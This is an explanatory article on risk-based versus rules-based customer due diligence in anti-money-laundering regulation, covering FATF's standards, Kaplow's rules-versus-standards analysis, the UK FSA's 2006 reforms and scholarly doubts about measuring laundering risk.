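# Risk-based and rules-based approaches to financial crime supervision

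## What customer checks are and two ways to require them

Customer due diligence is the set of checks that a bank or other firm makes on who a customer is, who owns it and what the account is for, when the customer first arrives and for as long as it stays. Almost every country requires these checks by law to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Some laws fix the same checks in advance for every firm, while others tell each firm to assess its own risks and check accordingly. Over the past two decades many countries have given firms more discretion, and critics say the results have been poor. Governments that want companies to check the customers who rent their computing power to train large AI models now face the same choice.

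Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime so that they seem to come from a lawful source. A drug wholesaler who buys a house with €300,000 in cash will invite questions. He can instead mix the cash with a restaurant's takings, move the money through several companies as loans and invoices, and receive it as what looks like a dividend. The textbook names for these steps are placement, layering and integration, though many schemes skip one. A fraudster whose victims pay by bank transfer, for example, has no cash to place. In terrorist financing, the money may be lawful at the start, and the crime lies in what it pays for.

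Launderers need accounts, companies and property, and the people who provide these see transactions as they happen, which the police usually do not. The law therefore requires them to check their customers, keep records, and report suspicions to a financial intelligence unit, the national office that passes such reports to investigators. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. The system rests on the premise, stated in FATF's *Guidance on Risk-Based Supervision* (2021), that preventing laundering protects communities better than prosecuting it afterwards. The duties apply to banks, crypto-asset firms, casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, and firms that set up companies and trusts for others. Countries can add other trades if they think the risk warrants it.

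Supervisors monitor whether all these firms carry out customer checks. Some countries have a single authority for every regulated firm. Others assign some firms to the bank regulator or the tax office, or divide them among several agencies and professional bodies such as bar associations. FATF does not prescribe any of these arrangements, but notes that the choice can affect which firms get attention, because an authority that also oversees banks may judge the risk in estate agency quite differently from one that oversees only the non-financial trades.

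### One customer, from application to monitoring

A hypothetical company imports ceramic tiles from Morocco. It is two years old, employs four people, and wants an account to pay suppliers abroad. Its director owns 80 percent of the shares. A holding company in Cyprus, owned by the director's uncle, owns the other 20 percent.

The bank starts with identification. It asks the customer for the company's name, registration number and address, and the director's name and date of birth. It then verifies these details against evidence from other sources, such as the company register, a passport or a commercial database.

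The bank then wants to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. A holding company is not a person, so someone has to trace the ownership through the Cypriot firm to the uncle.

Then the bank asks what the account is for. The director expects to send about €40,000 a month to two Moroccan tile makers and to receive payments from builders' merchants at home. The bank can later compare the account's activity with this answer. Suppose that in the second year €250,000 arrives from a company in a country where the importer has no customers, and leaves the next day for an electronics trader. Monitoring should catch the mismatch. The bank asks for an explanation and, if it gets no good one, reports its suspicion. Importers deserve this attention because an invoice justifies a payment abroad, and inflating it lets them move extra money out of the country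 disguised as ordinary trade.

### The same company under a list and under a risk assessment

Now suppose the law contains a fixed list. The bank must obtain a register extract less than three months old, a certified copy of the director's passport, a utility bill as proof of her address, identity documents for everyone who owns more than 25 percent, and a signed statement of the account's purpose. An employee collects the five items and opens the account. The bank must collect the same five items from a florist as from a dealer in scrap gold.

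With this list, the director knows what to bring, the bank knows when it has finished, and an inspector can check the file in minutes. But the uncle's 20 percent is below the threshold, so nobody asks about him. The director also moved house last month and has no utility bill in her name, so a harmless application stalls. Lawyers would call the list underinclusive because it misses a case it ought to reach, and overinclusive because it catches one it ought to leave alone.

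Under a risk assessment the bank begins by asking how this company could serve a launderer, and weighs four things:

- Customer: a young company in a plain trade, with one owner behind a foreign holding company.
- Country: Morocco for the goods, Cyprus for the shares.
- Product: an account with international transfers but little cash.
- Channel: an online application, so no employee has met the director.

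The bank decides the risk is medium. It accepts a database match in place of the utility bill. It asks about the uncle and where the money for his stake came from, and it sets an alert for large payments to or from countries outside the expected pattern. If the director had owned the whole company, bought her tiles domestically and applied in person, the bank might have chosen simplified due diligence, the lighter set of checks for lower-risk customers. If the uncle had been a minister in a foreign government, the bank would have used enhanced due diligence, which involves evidence of the source of funds, approval by a senior manager and more frequent reviews.

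Another bank, with no experience of Moroccan trade, might rate the same importer high risk or turn it away. Both banks may have acted sensibly, but neither can be sure until an inspector reads the file.

### Giving a duty its content before or after the act

Behind the two regimes lies an old distinction in legal theory. A rule has its content before anyone acts: identify every owner above 25 percent. A standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a supervisor or a court decides whether what the firm did was good enough: take reasonable measures to find out who owns the customer. (FATF's "standards" are something else, an agreed set of international requirements that contains duties of both kinds.)

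In a rules-based approach, the law or the supervisor sets in advance which checks every firm must make. In a risk-based approach, each firm assesses its own risks and tailors its checks to them, and the supervisor judges whether the result is adequate. People who praise the flexibility of the risk-based approach tend to focus on the firm's role, while most complaints are about the supervisor's.

The standard economic treatment is by the Harvard law professor Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, who compared the two forms by what they cost and who pays. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody must study the problem and settle the answers before any case arises. Standards cost more to use. Each person subject to one must work out what it demands, and each adjudicator must work it out again when judging past conduct. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often the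 question comes up. Let D be the extra cost of writing the rule, N the number of accounts that firms open, s the saving per account when staff can look the answer up, M the number of files that supervisors review, and t the saving on each review. If the two forms lead to equally good checks, the rule is cheaper when

D < N × s + M × t.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a detailed rule costs €2 million more to prepare than a general standard, leaving reviews aside. If the rule covers 500,000 ordinary personal accounts a year and saves €10 on each, it recovers the extra cost in under five months. If it covers 2,000 unusual trusts a year and saves €200 on each, that takes five years, and the way the trusts are structured may have changed by then. This favors rules for frequent, similar cases and standards for rare, varied ones.

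The two forms seldom lead to equally good checks, though, and there are arguments for each. Kaplow pointed out that people who can easily learn what a rule requires are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. But a standard lets the bank use what it knows about the tile importer, which the legislature does not know. FATF relies on this when it says that a properly implemented risk-based approach leaves more decisions to the people best placed to make them. Launderers can also read the rules, and if the threshold is 25 percent, some of them will hold 24 percent.

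Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A legislature could sort companies into twenty classes by trade, country and ownership, and prescribe different checks for each. Those requirements would respond to risk, but they would all still be rules. "Know your customer" is a simple command, yet it gives a bank almost no guidance in advance. A government that wants lighter checks on low-risk customers can therefore write the tiers itself instead of leaving the judgment to firms, if it knows enough to draw them well.

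Actual regimes combine fixed rules with judgments about risk. The 2003 US customer identification rule requires banks to collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before opening an account. Each bank then decides how to verify these details based on its own view of the risk. On November 17, 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau responsible for these rules, proposed new due diligence requirements that are more risk-based. The FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer and a bank supervisor, welcomed the proposal, and its chairman, Travis Hill, said that greater flexibility would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. Internationally, FATF accepts that countries with different legal and financial systems cannot all take identical measures, so it lets them adapt a common framework.

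Standards also become more rigid as supervisors apply them. Once an inspector has faulted one bank for failing to ask about a 20 percent shareholder, every bank that hears of it will start asking about such shareholders, even if the legal threshold is 25 percent. Demands that a supervisor makes beyond the text of the law, through guidance, inspections and findings, are usually called supervisory expectations. After enough inspections, a regime that is risk-based on paper can end up requiring a long list of checks that no legislature approved.

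### Risk-based checks and risk-based supervision

The phrase "risk-based" causes some confusion because it describes decisions by different people. FATF uses it for decisions about which firms the law covers, how those firms comply, and how supervisors oversee them. Risk-based supervision refers only to the last of these, where the supervisor gives more attention to the firms and sectors it judges riskier.

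A supervisor first estimates a firm's inherent risk, which is the exposure its business creates before any controls, and then rates the firm's controls. The risk left after controls is called residual risk. Supervisors often assess it with a grid that plots inherent risk against the quality of controls. Some of the evidence comes from ordinary business news. For example, FATF suggests that a firm aggressively expanding its market share may be more willing to take risks than one with a stable customer base.

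The importer's bank shows why the two need separate treatment. If it is a small savings bank with mostly local depositors, the supervisor may reasonably rate it low-risk and seldom visit. The importer could still be the bank's riskiest customer, and the bank would then need to check it more closely than any other. A supervisor can also adopt one practice without the other. It can choose which banks to inspect by risk but check each against the same fixed list, or it can visit every bank on a two-year cycle and judge each one's reasoning on its merits. FATF warns that moving supervisors away from the rules-based style takes time and a change of culture, so inspectors may well keep their old habits for years after a country changes its law.

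### Three charges against the risk-based approach

Critics say that the move to a risk-based approach produced tick-box compliance, inconsistent expectations and defensive over-compliance. Finding these problems under a risk-based regime does not show that the move caused them, since a fixed list of checks also produces some rote work by design. The useful evidence comes from comparing the same country before and after a change, or similar firms under different regimes.

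Tick-box compliance means completing and recording the required steps without regard to whether they reduce crime. FATF promotes risk-based supervision as a way to "move beyond a tick-box approach". The charge that risk-based supervision still produces tick-box compliance would gain support if files for very different customers looked alike, if inspectors' findings mostly concerned missing paperwork, or if spending on checks rose while investigators received no more useful information. It would lose support if checks varied with risk and penalties followed laundering that a firm could have caught. US authorities evidently see some problem here. Campbell's *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to stress "systemic" flaws in banks' programs over "isolated" ones (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US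 statute in the field). FinCEN and three other agencies had made a similar proposal in April, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, which quotes "isolated, technical, or immaterial" as the Federal Reserve's description of the failings that should matter less. The proposals suggest that banks had been cited for such failings, but they do not measure how common those citations were or whether a regime of fixed rules would have produced fewer.

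The complaint about inconsistent expectations is that firms cannot tell what will satisfy a supervisor, because the answer varies with the inspector, the agency or the year. The best test would be to give several inspectors the same customer file and compare their verdicts. Without that test, one can look for findings that contradict each other, or for demands that grew while the law did not change. The complaint would be weaker if inspectors closely agreed or if firms could predict their own results. A recent American case shows a milder form of the problem. Regulators did not require banks to verify customers' citizenship under an executive order of May 2026, but Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*, reported that new guidance led by FinCEN left banks, especially smaller ones, unsure what examiners would now expect. This uncertainty was reported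 soon after an announcement and may fade, and it is not yet evidence that examiners disagree. The greater uncertainty among smaller banks fits Kaplow's account of costs, since a small bank spreads the expense of interpreting a vague demand over fewer customers.

Defensive over-compliance means checking more than the risk warrants in order to avoid blame or penalties. A firm free to do less might still do this, depending on its incentives. The signs would be low-risk customers facing the same demands as high-risk ones, banks closing the accounts of whole trades, and checks that increase after another bank is fined even though the customers have not changed. Wide use of simplified due diligence would count against the charge, as would extra checks that find enough laundering to justify their cost. This charge is the hardest to settle because it requires a measure of risk that does not come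 from the firm itself, and successful laundering rarely shows up in statistics. If excessive checks lead every bank to turn the tile importer away, it may start paying its suppliers through informal channels. FATF itself cautions that risk pushed into the unregulated economy stays there with nobody checking it.

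## How the international standard moved from fixed rules to risk

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 to tackle the laundering of drug money. In 1990 FATF issued Forty Recommendations for governments to write into their laws. These set mostly fixed duties for banks. A bank had to identify every customer from an official or other reliable document, keep its records for at least five years, refuse anonymous accounts, and look into large or unusual transactions that had no visible lawful purpose. The text gave banks no general permission to do less for low-risk customers.

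In the 1996 version of its standard, FATF let each country decide whether to exempt special situations, such as a business that carried out a financial activity only occasionally or on a small scale. A hotel that changed foreign currency for its guests could be exempted, for example. Legislatures therefore made some judgments about risk even then, but a firm covered by the rules had to apply the same checks to all its customers.

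### Discretion over how far to check

FATF rewrote the Recommendations in 2003. Customer due diligence now had four parts, from identification to monitoring. A firm had to do all four, but it could decide how far to take each one "on a risk sensitive basis". In *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (2024), the economist Joras Ferwerda and the criminologist Peter Reuter treat that phrase as the formal start of the risk-based approach, which they say stayed optional until 2012.

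The risk-based approach gave banks less discretion than its name suggests. An importer's bank, for example, could accept a database match instead of a utility bill, but it still had to establish who owned the company. Banks had to apply enhanced checks to higher-risk customers, and countries could let them apply reduced checks to low-risk ones.

In 2007 FATF published guidance on the risk-based approach, which it had drawn up with banks and securities firms. It argued for the approach mainly on grounds of efficiency, warning that giving every customer equal attention could turn into a tick-box exercise, with staff working to satisfy the regulator instead of looking for launderers. Critics now commonly make the same complaint about the risk-based approach.

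FATF's guidance divided risk by country, customer, and product or service. *Re-thinking de-risking*, a 2021 paper, criticized this division. FATF let firms decide how much weight to give each category, so two banks could score the same importer differently while both following the guidance.

### Recommendation 1 and the duties that stayed fixed

In 2012 FATF put risk at the front of its standard with a new Recommendation 1, which required every country to identify, assess and understand its money laundering risks, name an authority or mechanism to coordinate the work, and match its measures to those risks. Firms had to assess their own risks too. FATF again gave the efficient use of resources as its reason, calling the risk-based approach an "essential foundation" for it.

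A country had to make sure its regime dealt with any higher risks it found, but it could choose whether to allow simplified measures where risks were lower. A cautious government could therefore comply in full without ever permitting lighter checks.

Ferwerda and Reuter describe the new regime as one in which each firm had only to keep risk below a certain level, by whatever methods it chose. That overstates the change. FATF never set such a level, and a good many duties applied whatever the risk. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a reprint by FATF's Caribbean sister body of the wording in force before 2025, bans anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. It also lists the occasions on which a financial institution must check a customer:

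- when it starts a business relationship;
- when someone without an account makes a transaction above $15,000 or €15,000, or certain wire transfers;
- when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing;
- when it doubts the identification data it already holds.

A firm that cannot complete the checks must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and must consider reporting a suspicion. FATF also names some situations as higher-risk in advance, including accounts for foreign politicians. Under CFATF's *Recommendation 1*, a firm must apply all the special measures for such activities, though it may vary their extent. If the importer's uncle were a foreign minister, the bank would need the senior manager's approval even if it thought he seemed harmless.

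Simplified checks also had conditions. A country could designate lower-risk categories if they fitted its national risk assessment. It could also let firms identify lower-risk customers themselves. In either case, the firm had to keep its own written risk assessment up to date and be able to show the supervisor what it was based on. The firm could then verify identity after the account opened, update the file less often, or infer the account's purpose from its type. If it suspected laundering, it had to stop using simplified checks immediately. Full exemption was harder to get. A country had to show that the risk was low and keep the exemption to strictly limited circumstances, or confine it to the occasional and small-scale activity already mentioned in the 1996 text.

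These conditions made the ordinary check the easy choice. A bank can ask the florist for the usual documents without explanation, but it needs an analysis on file to ask for fewer. For a handful of florists, that analysis may cost more than collecting the documents. It is more likely to be worth the expense for a large category of similar accounts, because one assessment can cover them all.

### What FATF's own evaluations found

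Supervisors now had to judge these assessments, and in March 2021 FATF published non-binding guidance on how to do it. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publish guidance to support global supervisors in implementing a risk-based approach* (2021), a post on a financial regulation blog, reports that this widened earlier guidance from 2015 to cover crypto-asset firms and trades that had come under the rules more recently, such as estate agents and the art market. Under the new guidance, each supervisor should put its assessment of the sectors and firms it oversees in writing. FATF's *What is the scope and purpose of supervisory risk assessments?* (2021) states that the assessment should cover threat, vulnerability and consequence.

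By then, FATF was well into a round of country evaluations that tested, for the first time, whether firms' preventive measures worked in practice. Experts from other governments give each country 40 ratings for its laws and 11 for effectiveness. The effectiveness grades are low, moderate, substantial and high, and FATF counts the top two as effective. FATF (2022) pooled the results for 120 countries.

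| Share with satisfactory ratings | FATF members | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, averaged over the 40 Recommendations | 85% | 73% |
| Understanding risks and responding to them | 83% | 19% |
| Supervision | 17% | 7% |
| Preventive measures by firms | 0% | 3% |

Only about one country in ten supervised its firms effectively. For preventive measures, 97 percent of countries received a low or moderate rating, and no FATF member was rated above moderate. Inadequate laws did not explain the members' ratings, since 97 percent of them had satisfactory rules on customer checks and record-keeping, up from half in the previous round of evaluations.

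A closer reading of 59 of the reports showed that financial supervisors in about 60 percent of these countries understood the risks well, but only 17 percent applied a risk-based approach to a large extent. Among supervisors of the non-financial trades, 3 percent did so, and 46 percent did not apply the approach at all. Banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the risks in 72 percent of the countries, estate agents in 10 percent, and firms that set up companies and trusts in 6 percent.

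FATF concluded that financial and non-financial firms still took a tick-box approach to prevention. It also criticized many governments for taking the same approach to passing laws, without attention to results.

Fifteen years after the 2007 guidance, the body that had promoted the risk-based approach as a cure for rote compliance reported that such compliance was still common. The ratings do not show that the approach made things worse. Earlier rounds have no comparable ratings for firms' preventive measures, so there is no baseline from the years of fixed rules. The scores also record assessors' opinions rather than amounts laundered. After thirty years of the international system, Ferwerda and Reuter found no study that establishes whether it has reduced laundering or the crimes behind it.

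FATF attributes the low scores partly to countries starting late. Nearly two-thirds of the sampled countries had finished a risk assessment within the year before the assessors arrived, and for more than half it was their first. That left little time to retrain inspectors. The late start is a weaker explanation for FATF's own members. Most of them scored well on understanding risk but their firms did not, so what the ministries had learned had not yet changed much in the firms' daily work.

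### The 2025 revision

Some of the problems came from firms doing too much to comply. In 2021 FATF began a project on its standards' unintended consequences, such as banks dropping whole groups of customers, people losing access to financial services, and pressure on charities. FATF's *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion* (2024) presented a revision of Recommendation 1 as part of that work.

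The argument behind this change predates it. Nobody monitors money in the informal economy, so bringing people into banks can help control crime as well as promote financial inclusion. FATF took up this view under its Dutch presidency in 2009, when it was still new, according to *Revised FATF guidance on inclusion finalized*, a note from CGAP, a group that promotes access to finance.

FATF (2025) announced the final changes on February 25, 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 140 responses. It cited the roughly 1.4 billion people who have no bank account. The main changes were these:

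- Countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower. Before, they could choose whether to allow them.
- Firms must consider varying their measures with the type and level of risk.
- Supervisors must take into account what a firm has done to reduce its risks, as well as the risks themselves, so that a partial view does not push firms into overcompliance.
- Opening an account remotely counts as a potential sign of higher risk only if the firm has no suitable safeguards in place.
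- Measures must be "proportionate" to risk, where the old text said "commensurate". FATF defines a proportionate measure as one that corresponds appropriately to the identified risk and effectively mitigates it.

The first change removes the imbalance in the 2012 standard, at least for governments. Firms have a weaker duty, since a bank can consider lighter checks for florists and then decide against them. The change on remote account opening would help the tile importer, whose online application would no longer count against her if the bank used a reliable digital identity check.

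The change for supervisors may matter most, because a bank has little reason to design careful safeguards for a risky trade if the inspector looks only at the trade. But judging whether safeguards work takes more skill than counting risky customers, and in 2022 many supervisors were struggling with the simpler task. Banks may also interpret the new definition differently, with nervous ones taking "effectively mitigates" as a reason to add checks and confident ones taking "corresponds" as permission to drop some.

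On June 22, 2025, FATF updated its guidance on financial inclusion to match the 2025 revision of its standard. The guidance is non-binding. It collects examples from richer and poorer countries and does not prescribe a single model, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025). FATF still publishes its 2021 guidance on supervision in its old form, but now warns that it does not reflect the 2025 revision and refers readers to the newer guidance on inclusion and on risk assessment.

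### Can anyone measure the risk?

All these texts assume that somebody can tell a high-risk customer from a low-risk one, which scholars doubted early on. *The risk-based approach to AML* (Demetis and Angell, 2007) argued that regulators had oversimplified the idea of risk and that sorting it into categories produced paradoxes. *Money laundering regulation and risk-based decision-making* (Ross and Hannan, 2007) objected that the concept remained vague and left agencies uncertain about what they had to do.

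Demetis (2012) later put the objection more bluntly in *Unweaving the Anti Money Laundering and Counter Terrorist Financing System*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Risk managers usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its impact. For money laundering, he said, both numbers are unknown, so their product is nonsense. In his view, sorting customers into categories does not help, because each category contains both launderers and legitimate customers. Shops that take a lot of cash may count as high-risk, for example, but only some are laundering fronts and most are legitimate businesses. *Re-thinking de-risking* finds the same paradox in the treatment of politicians, whom banks class as high-risk and then sort again into high-risk and low-risk politicians.

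Experience does not easily solve the problem, because a bank cannot directly observe p, the share of customers in a group who launder money. It sees only p × s, where s is the share of those launderers it catches. Suppose a bank has 10,000 shopkeepers and 10,000 salaried employees as customers, with 20 launderers in each group. It watches the shopkeepers closely and catches 10 launderers, but watches the employees lightly and catches 2. The shopkeepers now look five times as risky, although both groups have the same share of launderers. A risk-based approach deliberately makes s differ between groups, so a bank's results will tend to confirm its first guess about which group is riskier.

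Most of the alerts that banks' monitoring software produces are false alarms. In a survey that Demetis described in the lecture, 40 percent of financial institutions said that no more than 1 percent of alerts still looked suspicious after an analyst had reviewed them. He did not give the number of respondents, and an analyst's suspicion does not prove laundering.

Governments have not done much better. Ferwerda and Reuter examined the published national risk assessments of eight countries that the International Monetary Fund considers systemically important, and judged that none showed more than minimal competence. Most of the governments relied on expert opinion but did not follow established methods for gathering it. They also misread suspicious activity reports, which can be misinterpreted in the same way as the bank's figures above. Only the Dutch authorities explained how they had collected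 and analyzed their data.

Ferwerda and Reuter partly blame FATF's 2013 guidance, which defined risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It defined threats to include people, objects, funds and activities, and listed more than 150 factors with no common unit for adding them up. Threat and vulnerability also depend on each other, since launderers go where controls are weak. FATF recommended the same three components to supervisors in 2021 and issued new guidance on national assessments in late 2024.

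This verdict contrasts with that of FATF's assessors, who were satisfied with the understanding of risk in 83 percent of FATF members. The assessors interview officials and give credit for coordination and policy, while Ferwerda and Reuter read only what governments had published. They call their test one-sided because a bad assessment raises serious doubt about a government's competence but a good one proves little. A ministry may well know more than it publishes, but unpublished knowledge is of little use to a bank, which needs to know how the risks compare before it can act on them.

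Defenders of the risk-based approach have mostly answered that it can work without exact measurement. De Wit (2007) argued in *A risk-based approach to AML* that regulators and financial institutions should cooperate on standards within it, so that a country gets the best protection it can afford. This argument supports setting priorities but provides no way to check whether they are right.

Despite their harsh findings, Ferwerda and Reuter go further toward an answer. A government needs to know at least which sectors are riskier than others, even if it doesn't know the total amount laundered. They think it could learn this from properly structured expert surveys, better transaction databases and "mystery shopping", in which researchers pose as customers and record which firms ask questions. Mystery shopping tests a firm's defenses directly, without depending on what the firm has already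 caught, but it doesn't measure how many launderers actually turn up.

Another answer is to use a proxy. *Know your red flags* (2025), a working paper from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, scores each transaction by combining its value with an index of financial secrecy for the countries involved. The paper applies the score to the FinCEN files, a leaked collection of banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and presents the score as free of subjective or political judgment. But choosing secrecy as the proxy is itself a judgment, and one that a group campaigning against tax havens would be expected to make. The leaked reports also contain only payments that banks already suspected, so this test cannot show how well the score would pick out laundering among ordinary transfers.

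Demetis proposed collecting richer data about customers, including what a bank's sales and marketing departments know, rather than going back to fixed rules. He remarked that no approach is without risk. Whoever chose the $15,000 threshold, for example, had decided that smaller one-off transactions mattered less, without knowing how much dirty money passes below it.

An inspector can verify that a bank obeyed a fixed threshold, even if nobody knows whether the threshold is set at the right level. Demetis reported that supervisors were already asking what criteria they should use to assess banks' own judgments of risk. If they have none, the easiest thing to inspect is the written assessment, and a bank can improve its paperwork much more easily than it can prove that it kept launderers out.

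## The United Kingdom's replacement of detailed rules with firms' own judgement

In the 1990s, before British banks wrote risk assessments for inspectors, someone opening an account typically brought a passport or driving licence as proof of identity and a utility bill as proof of address, and the branch filed copies. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the financial regulator that gained its full powers in 2001, could test a bank by sampling its files and counting those with something missing. It fined Royal Bank of Scotland £750,000 in December 2002 and Bank of Scotland £1.25 million in January 2004 because too many files lacked proper evidence of identity. The FSA did not have to prove that a launderer had used either bank. After fines like these, the safest policy for a bank was to demand the same documents from every customer, whether a pensioner opening a savings account or a second-hand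 car dealer.

### What the FSA withdrew in 2006

The FSA kept its own anti-money laundering (AML) requirements in a part of its Handbook called the Money Laundering Sourcebook. In 2005 it proposed to delete the sourcebook entirely. In an announcement carried by the financial news service Mondo Visione, the FSA said it wanted senior managers to answer for their firm's controls, "rather than simply treating AML as complying with detailed requirements". It also wanted less overlap between its rules, the legislation and the industry's guidance.

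The FSA confirmed the plan in January 2006, and the change took effect that August. MPA's *FSA to streamline money laundering rules for firms*, a trade magazine report, mentions "overwhelming support" from the industry and other respondents. The FSA hoped firms would move resources to the work most likely to deter and detect laundering. Firms had a reason to welcome fewer rules, so their support is weak evidence that the new regime would catch more criminals.

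The FSA replaced the Sourcebook with a few general provisions in its rules for senior management. The main one, a standard in Kaplow's terms, required "adequate policies and procedures" for complying with the law and for countering the risk that criminals would use the firm.

The old rules had also left much open. In an earlier overview for firms, *Money Laundering*, the FSA had called both its own rules and the government's Regulations "high level". For the detail, especially on identifying customers, it referred firms to guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), a body made up of financial trade associations. The FSA took this guidance into account when it judged a firm's compliance, both while the Sourcebook was in force and afterwards. A compliance officer who wanted to know what to accept as proof of address would therefore have consulted the JMLSG guidance in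 both 2005 and 2007, although by 2007 the JMLSG had rewritten it around the risk-based approach.

The guidance narrows the difference between rules and standards. A bank may depart from it, but a bank that follows it can cite it if an inspector questions its decisions. The trade associations also interpret the requirements once for all their members, which saves much of the cost that Kaplow associates with standards. Small banks benefit most, though they then have little reason to use their own judgement.

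The Money Laundering Regulations 2007, which implemented a European directive, gave the risk-based approach a firmer legal basis. As under FATF's 2003 text, a bank had to carry out every part of customer due diligence but could decide how far to take each one, as long as it could show the FSA that its choice fitted the risk. The Regulations still prescribed enhanced checks for three types of customer: banks outside the European Economic Area, customers who were not physically present to be identified, and politically exposed persons. The last group covered people who held prominent public office abroad or had done so in the past year, along with their immediate family and close associates. The tile importer would have faced enhanced checks because she applied online, even if the bank considered her low risk.

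### What inspectors found in the banks

In March 2008 the FSA reviewed how firms were using their new discretion. It visited 43 firms and surveyed about 90 small ones, according to *FCTR 5.1 Introduction*, which introduces a chapter of the financial crime guide maintained by the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The chapter lists examples of good and poor practice for firms to compare themselves with. Within two years of dropping its detailed rules, the FSA had begun to gather material from which firms could work out what it now expected.

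The FSA's *Banks' management of high money-laundering risk situations* (2011) reports the results of a later, more searching review. From May 2010, FSA staff made 35 visits to 27 banking groups, eight of them major banks and 19 medium-sized or small. The FSA chose them because their customers or products carried a high risk of laundering, not because it already doubted their controls. Before each visit, it collected the bank's policies, risk assessments, committee minutes and training records. During the visit, it interviewed the reporting officer and the managers responsible for risky customers, and read a sample of customer files.

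| Failing | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Took inadequate measures to establish where customers' wealth and funds came from | Three quarters |
| Applied no meaningful enhanced checks in higher-risk situations | Over half |
| Failed to review high-risk or politically exposed customers regularly | Nearly half |
| Lacked effective measures to identify politically exposed customers | More than a third |
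| Managed the records of customer checks inadequately | A third |
| Failed to review their own risk assessment regularly | A third |
| Seemed willing to accept very high laundering risk if the immediate reputational and regulatory risk was acceptable | Around a third |
| Had managers who seemed too close to customers to be objective | More than a quarter |

The FSA concluded that around three quarters of the banks, including most of the major ones, did not always manage high-risk customers effectively. These fractions are rough and the sample was small, so a third is about nine banking groups. The FSA itself decided what counted as "adequate" or "meaningful". It considered the sample representative of banks with risky business, a narrower group than British banks in general.

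The files show that some banks gave well-known risks low scores, sometimes openly, to avoid making enhanced checks on much of their business. One bank rated several higher-risk countries as low-risk because it had "lots of dealings" with them. Another rated a customer facing corruption allegations as low-risk because he came from a low-risk country. A small bank had designed a scoring system in which hardly anyone could be rated high-risk, and a different bank moved many of its customers from low risk to high one month before the inspectors arrived. However, the FSA thought that structured scoring had helped some banks make well-informed and consistent decisions.

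Tick-box compliance appeared mainly in correspondent banking, where one bank holds accounts for other banks and so handles payments for customers it has never met. Although banks had discretion here, several smaller ones collected documents about these other banks without any obvious assessment of their contents. Many relied too heavily on a yes-or-no industry questionnaire, and some copied the same text into their reviews year after year.

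The banks in the review also had to follow rules on wire transfers, and they did well at the fixed requirements but badly where they had to use judgment. Every transfer had to carry information about the payer, normally a name, address and account number, and the FSA had no major concerns about compliance with these rules. But the Regulations left the receiving bank to decide what to do about a paying bank that repeatedly sent incomplete details. The industry had no real strategy for this, and larger banks were worried about being the first to act. The comparison does not prove that fixed rules stop more crime. SWIFT, the messaging network that carries most international payments, automatically rejected a message only if a mandatory field was blank, so a payer described as "one of our customers" would get through.

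Some of these failings predate the 2006 change, which did not correct them. In March 2001 the FSA reported on how British banks had handled accounts linked to Sani Abacha, the former military ruler of Nigeria. In 2011 it said that a number of the weaknesses it found were the same as, or similar to, those in the 2001 report.

Inspectors found little sign of excessive caution in 2011. Many banks were too relaxed, especially about profitable customers. But the inspectors had focused on high-risk business, and a review of ordinary accounts might have found banks still making pensioners come back with another utility bill.

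The FSA referred two banks to its enforcement division at the time of the review. In 2012 it fined the private bank Coutts £8.75 million. *FSA delivers on AML promise* (2012), a note by the law firm RPC, traces the case to a visit in October 2010 and describes the failings in Coutts's controls over high-risk customers as serious and systemic. Ten years earlier, the typical offense had been a missing document, but a bank could now be fined for misjudging a customer even if its file was complete.

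### The people who make the judgments

Each British bank has a money laundering reporting officer, who receives suspicions from colleagues and decides which to pass on to the authorities. Prosecutors can charge an officer personally for failing to report when there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. In *Improving Anti-Money Laundering Compliance*, Bello used interviews to study these officers and developed what he calls "self-protecting theory", which holds that officers' need to protect themselves explains how they comply. He used grounded theory, a method in which the researcher builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. This kind of study can reveal motives that a file review would miss, but not how common they are. His suggestion that the theory applies to other kinds of compliance still needs testing.

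Self-protection and laxity could coexist at the banks of 2011 because they came from different people. Many of the relationship managers whom the FSA met were rewarded mainly for profit and new business, whatever their record on laundering controls, and at some banks they could override a customer's risk score without much evidence. A bank could easily employ both a reporting officer worried about blame and a manager chasing fees, and so might keep extensive records on a harmless customer but few on a lucrative one.

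In *From a risk-based to an uncertainty-based approach to anti-money laundering compliance*, Bello and Harvey (2017) argue that governments turned to the risk-based approach because prescriptive rules had led firms to tick boxes and file exponentially more suspicion reports. In their view, the risk-based approach then worked badly because the theory of risk does not suit money laundering. They propose an approach based on uncertainty instead.

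The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, using "risk" for situations where the odds are known and "uncertainty" for those where they are not. A fire insurer faces risk in this sense, because it knows roughly how many houses burn down each year. For the reasons Demetis gave, a bank has no similar estimate of how many of its shopkeepers launder money. If the odds are unknown, scoring a customer 62 out of 100 implies more precision than anyone has, and a supervisor who penalizes a bank for a wrong score is penalizing it for not knowing something it could not have known. A supervisor who took uncertainty seriously would judge officers on whether they asked sensible questions and acted on the answers.

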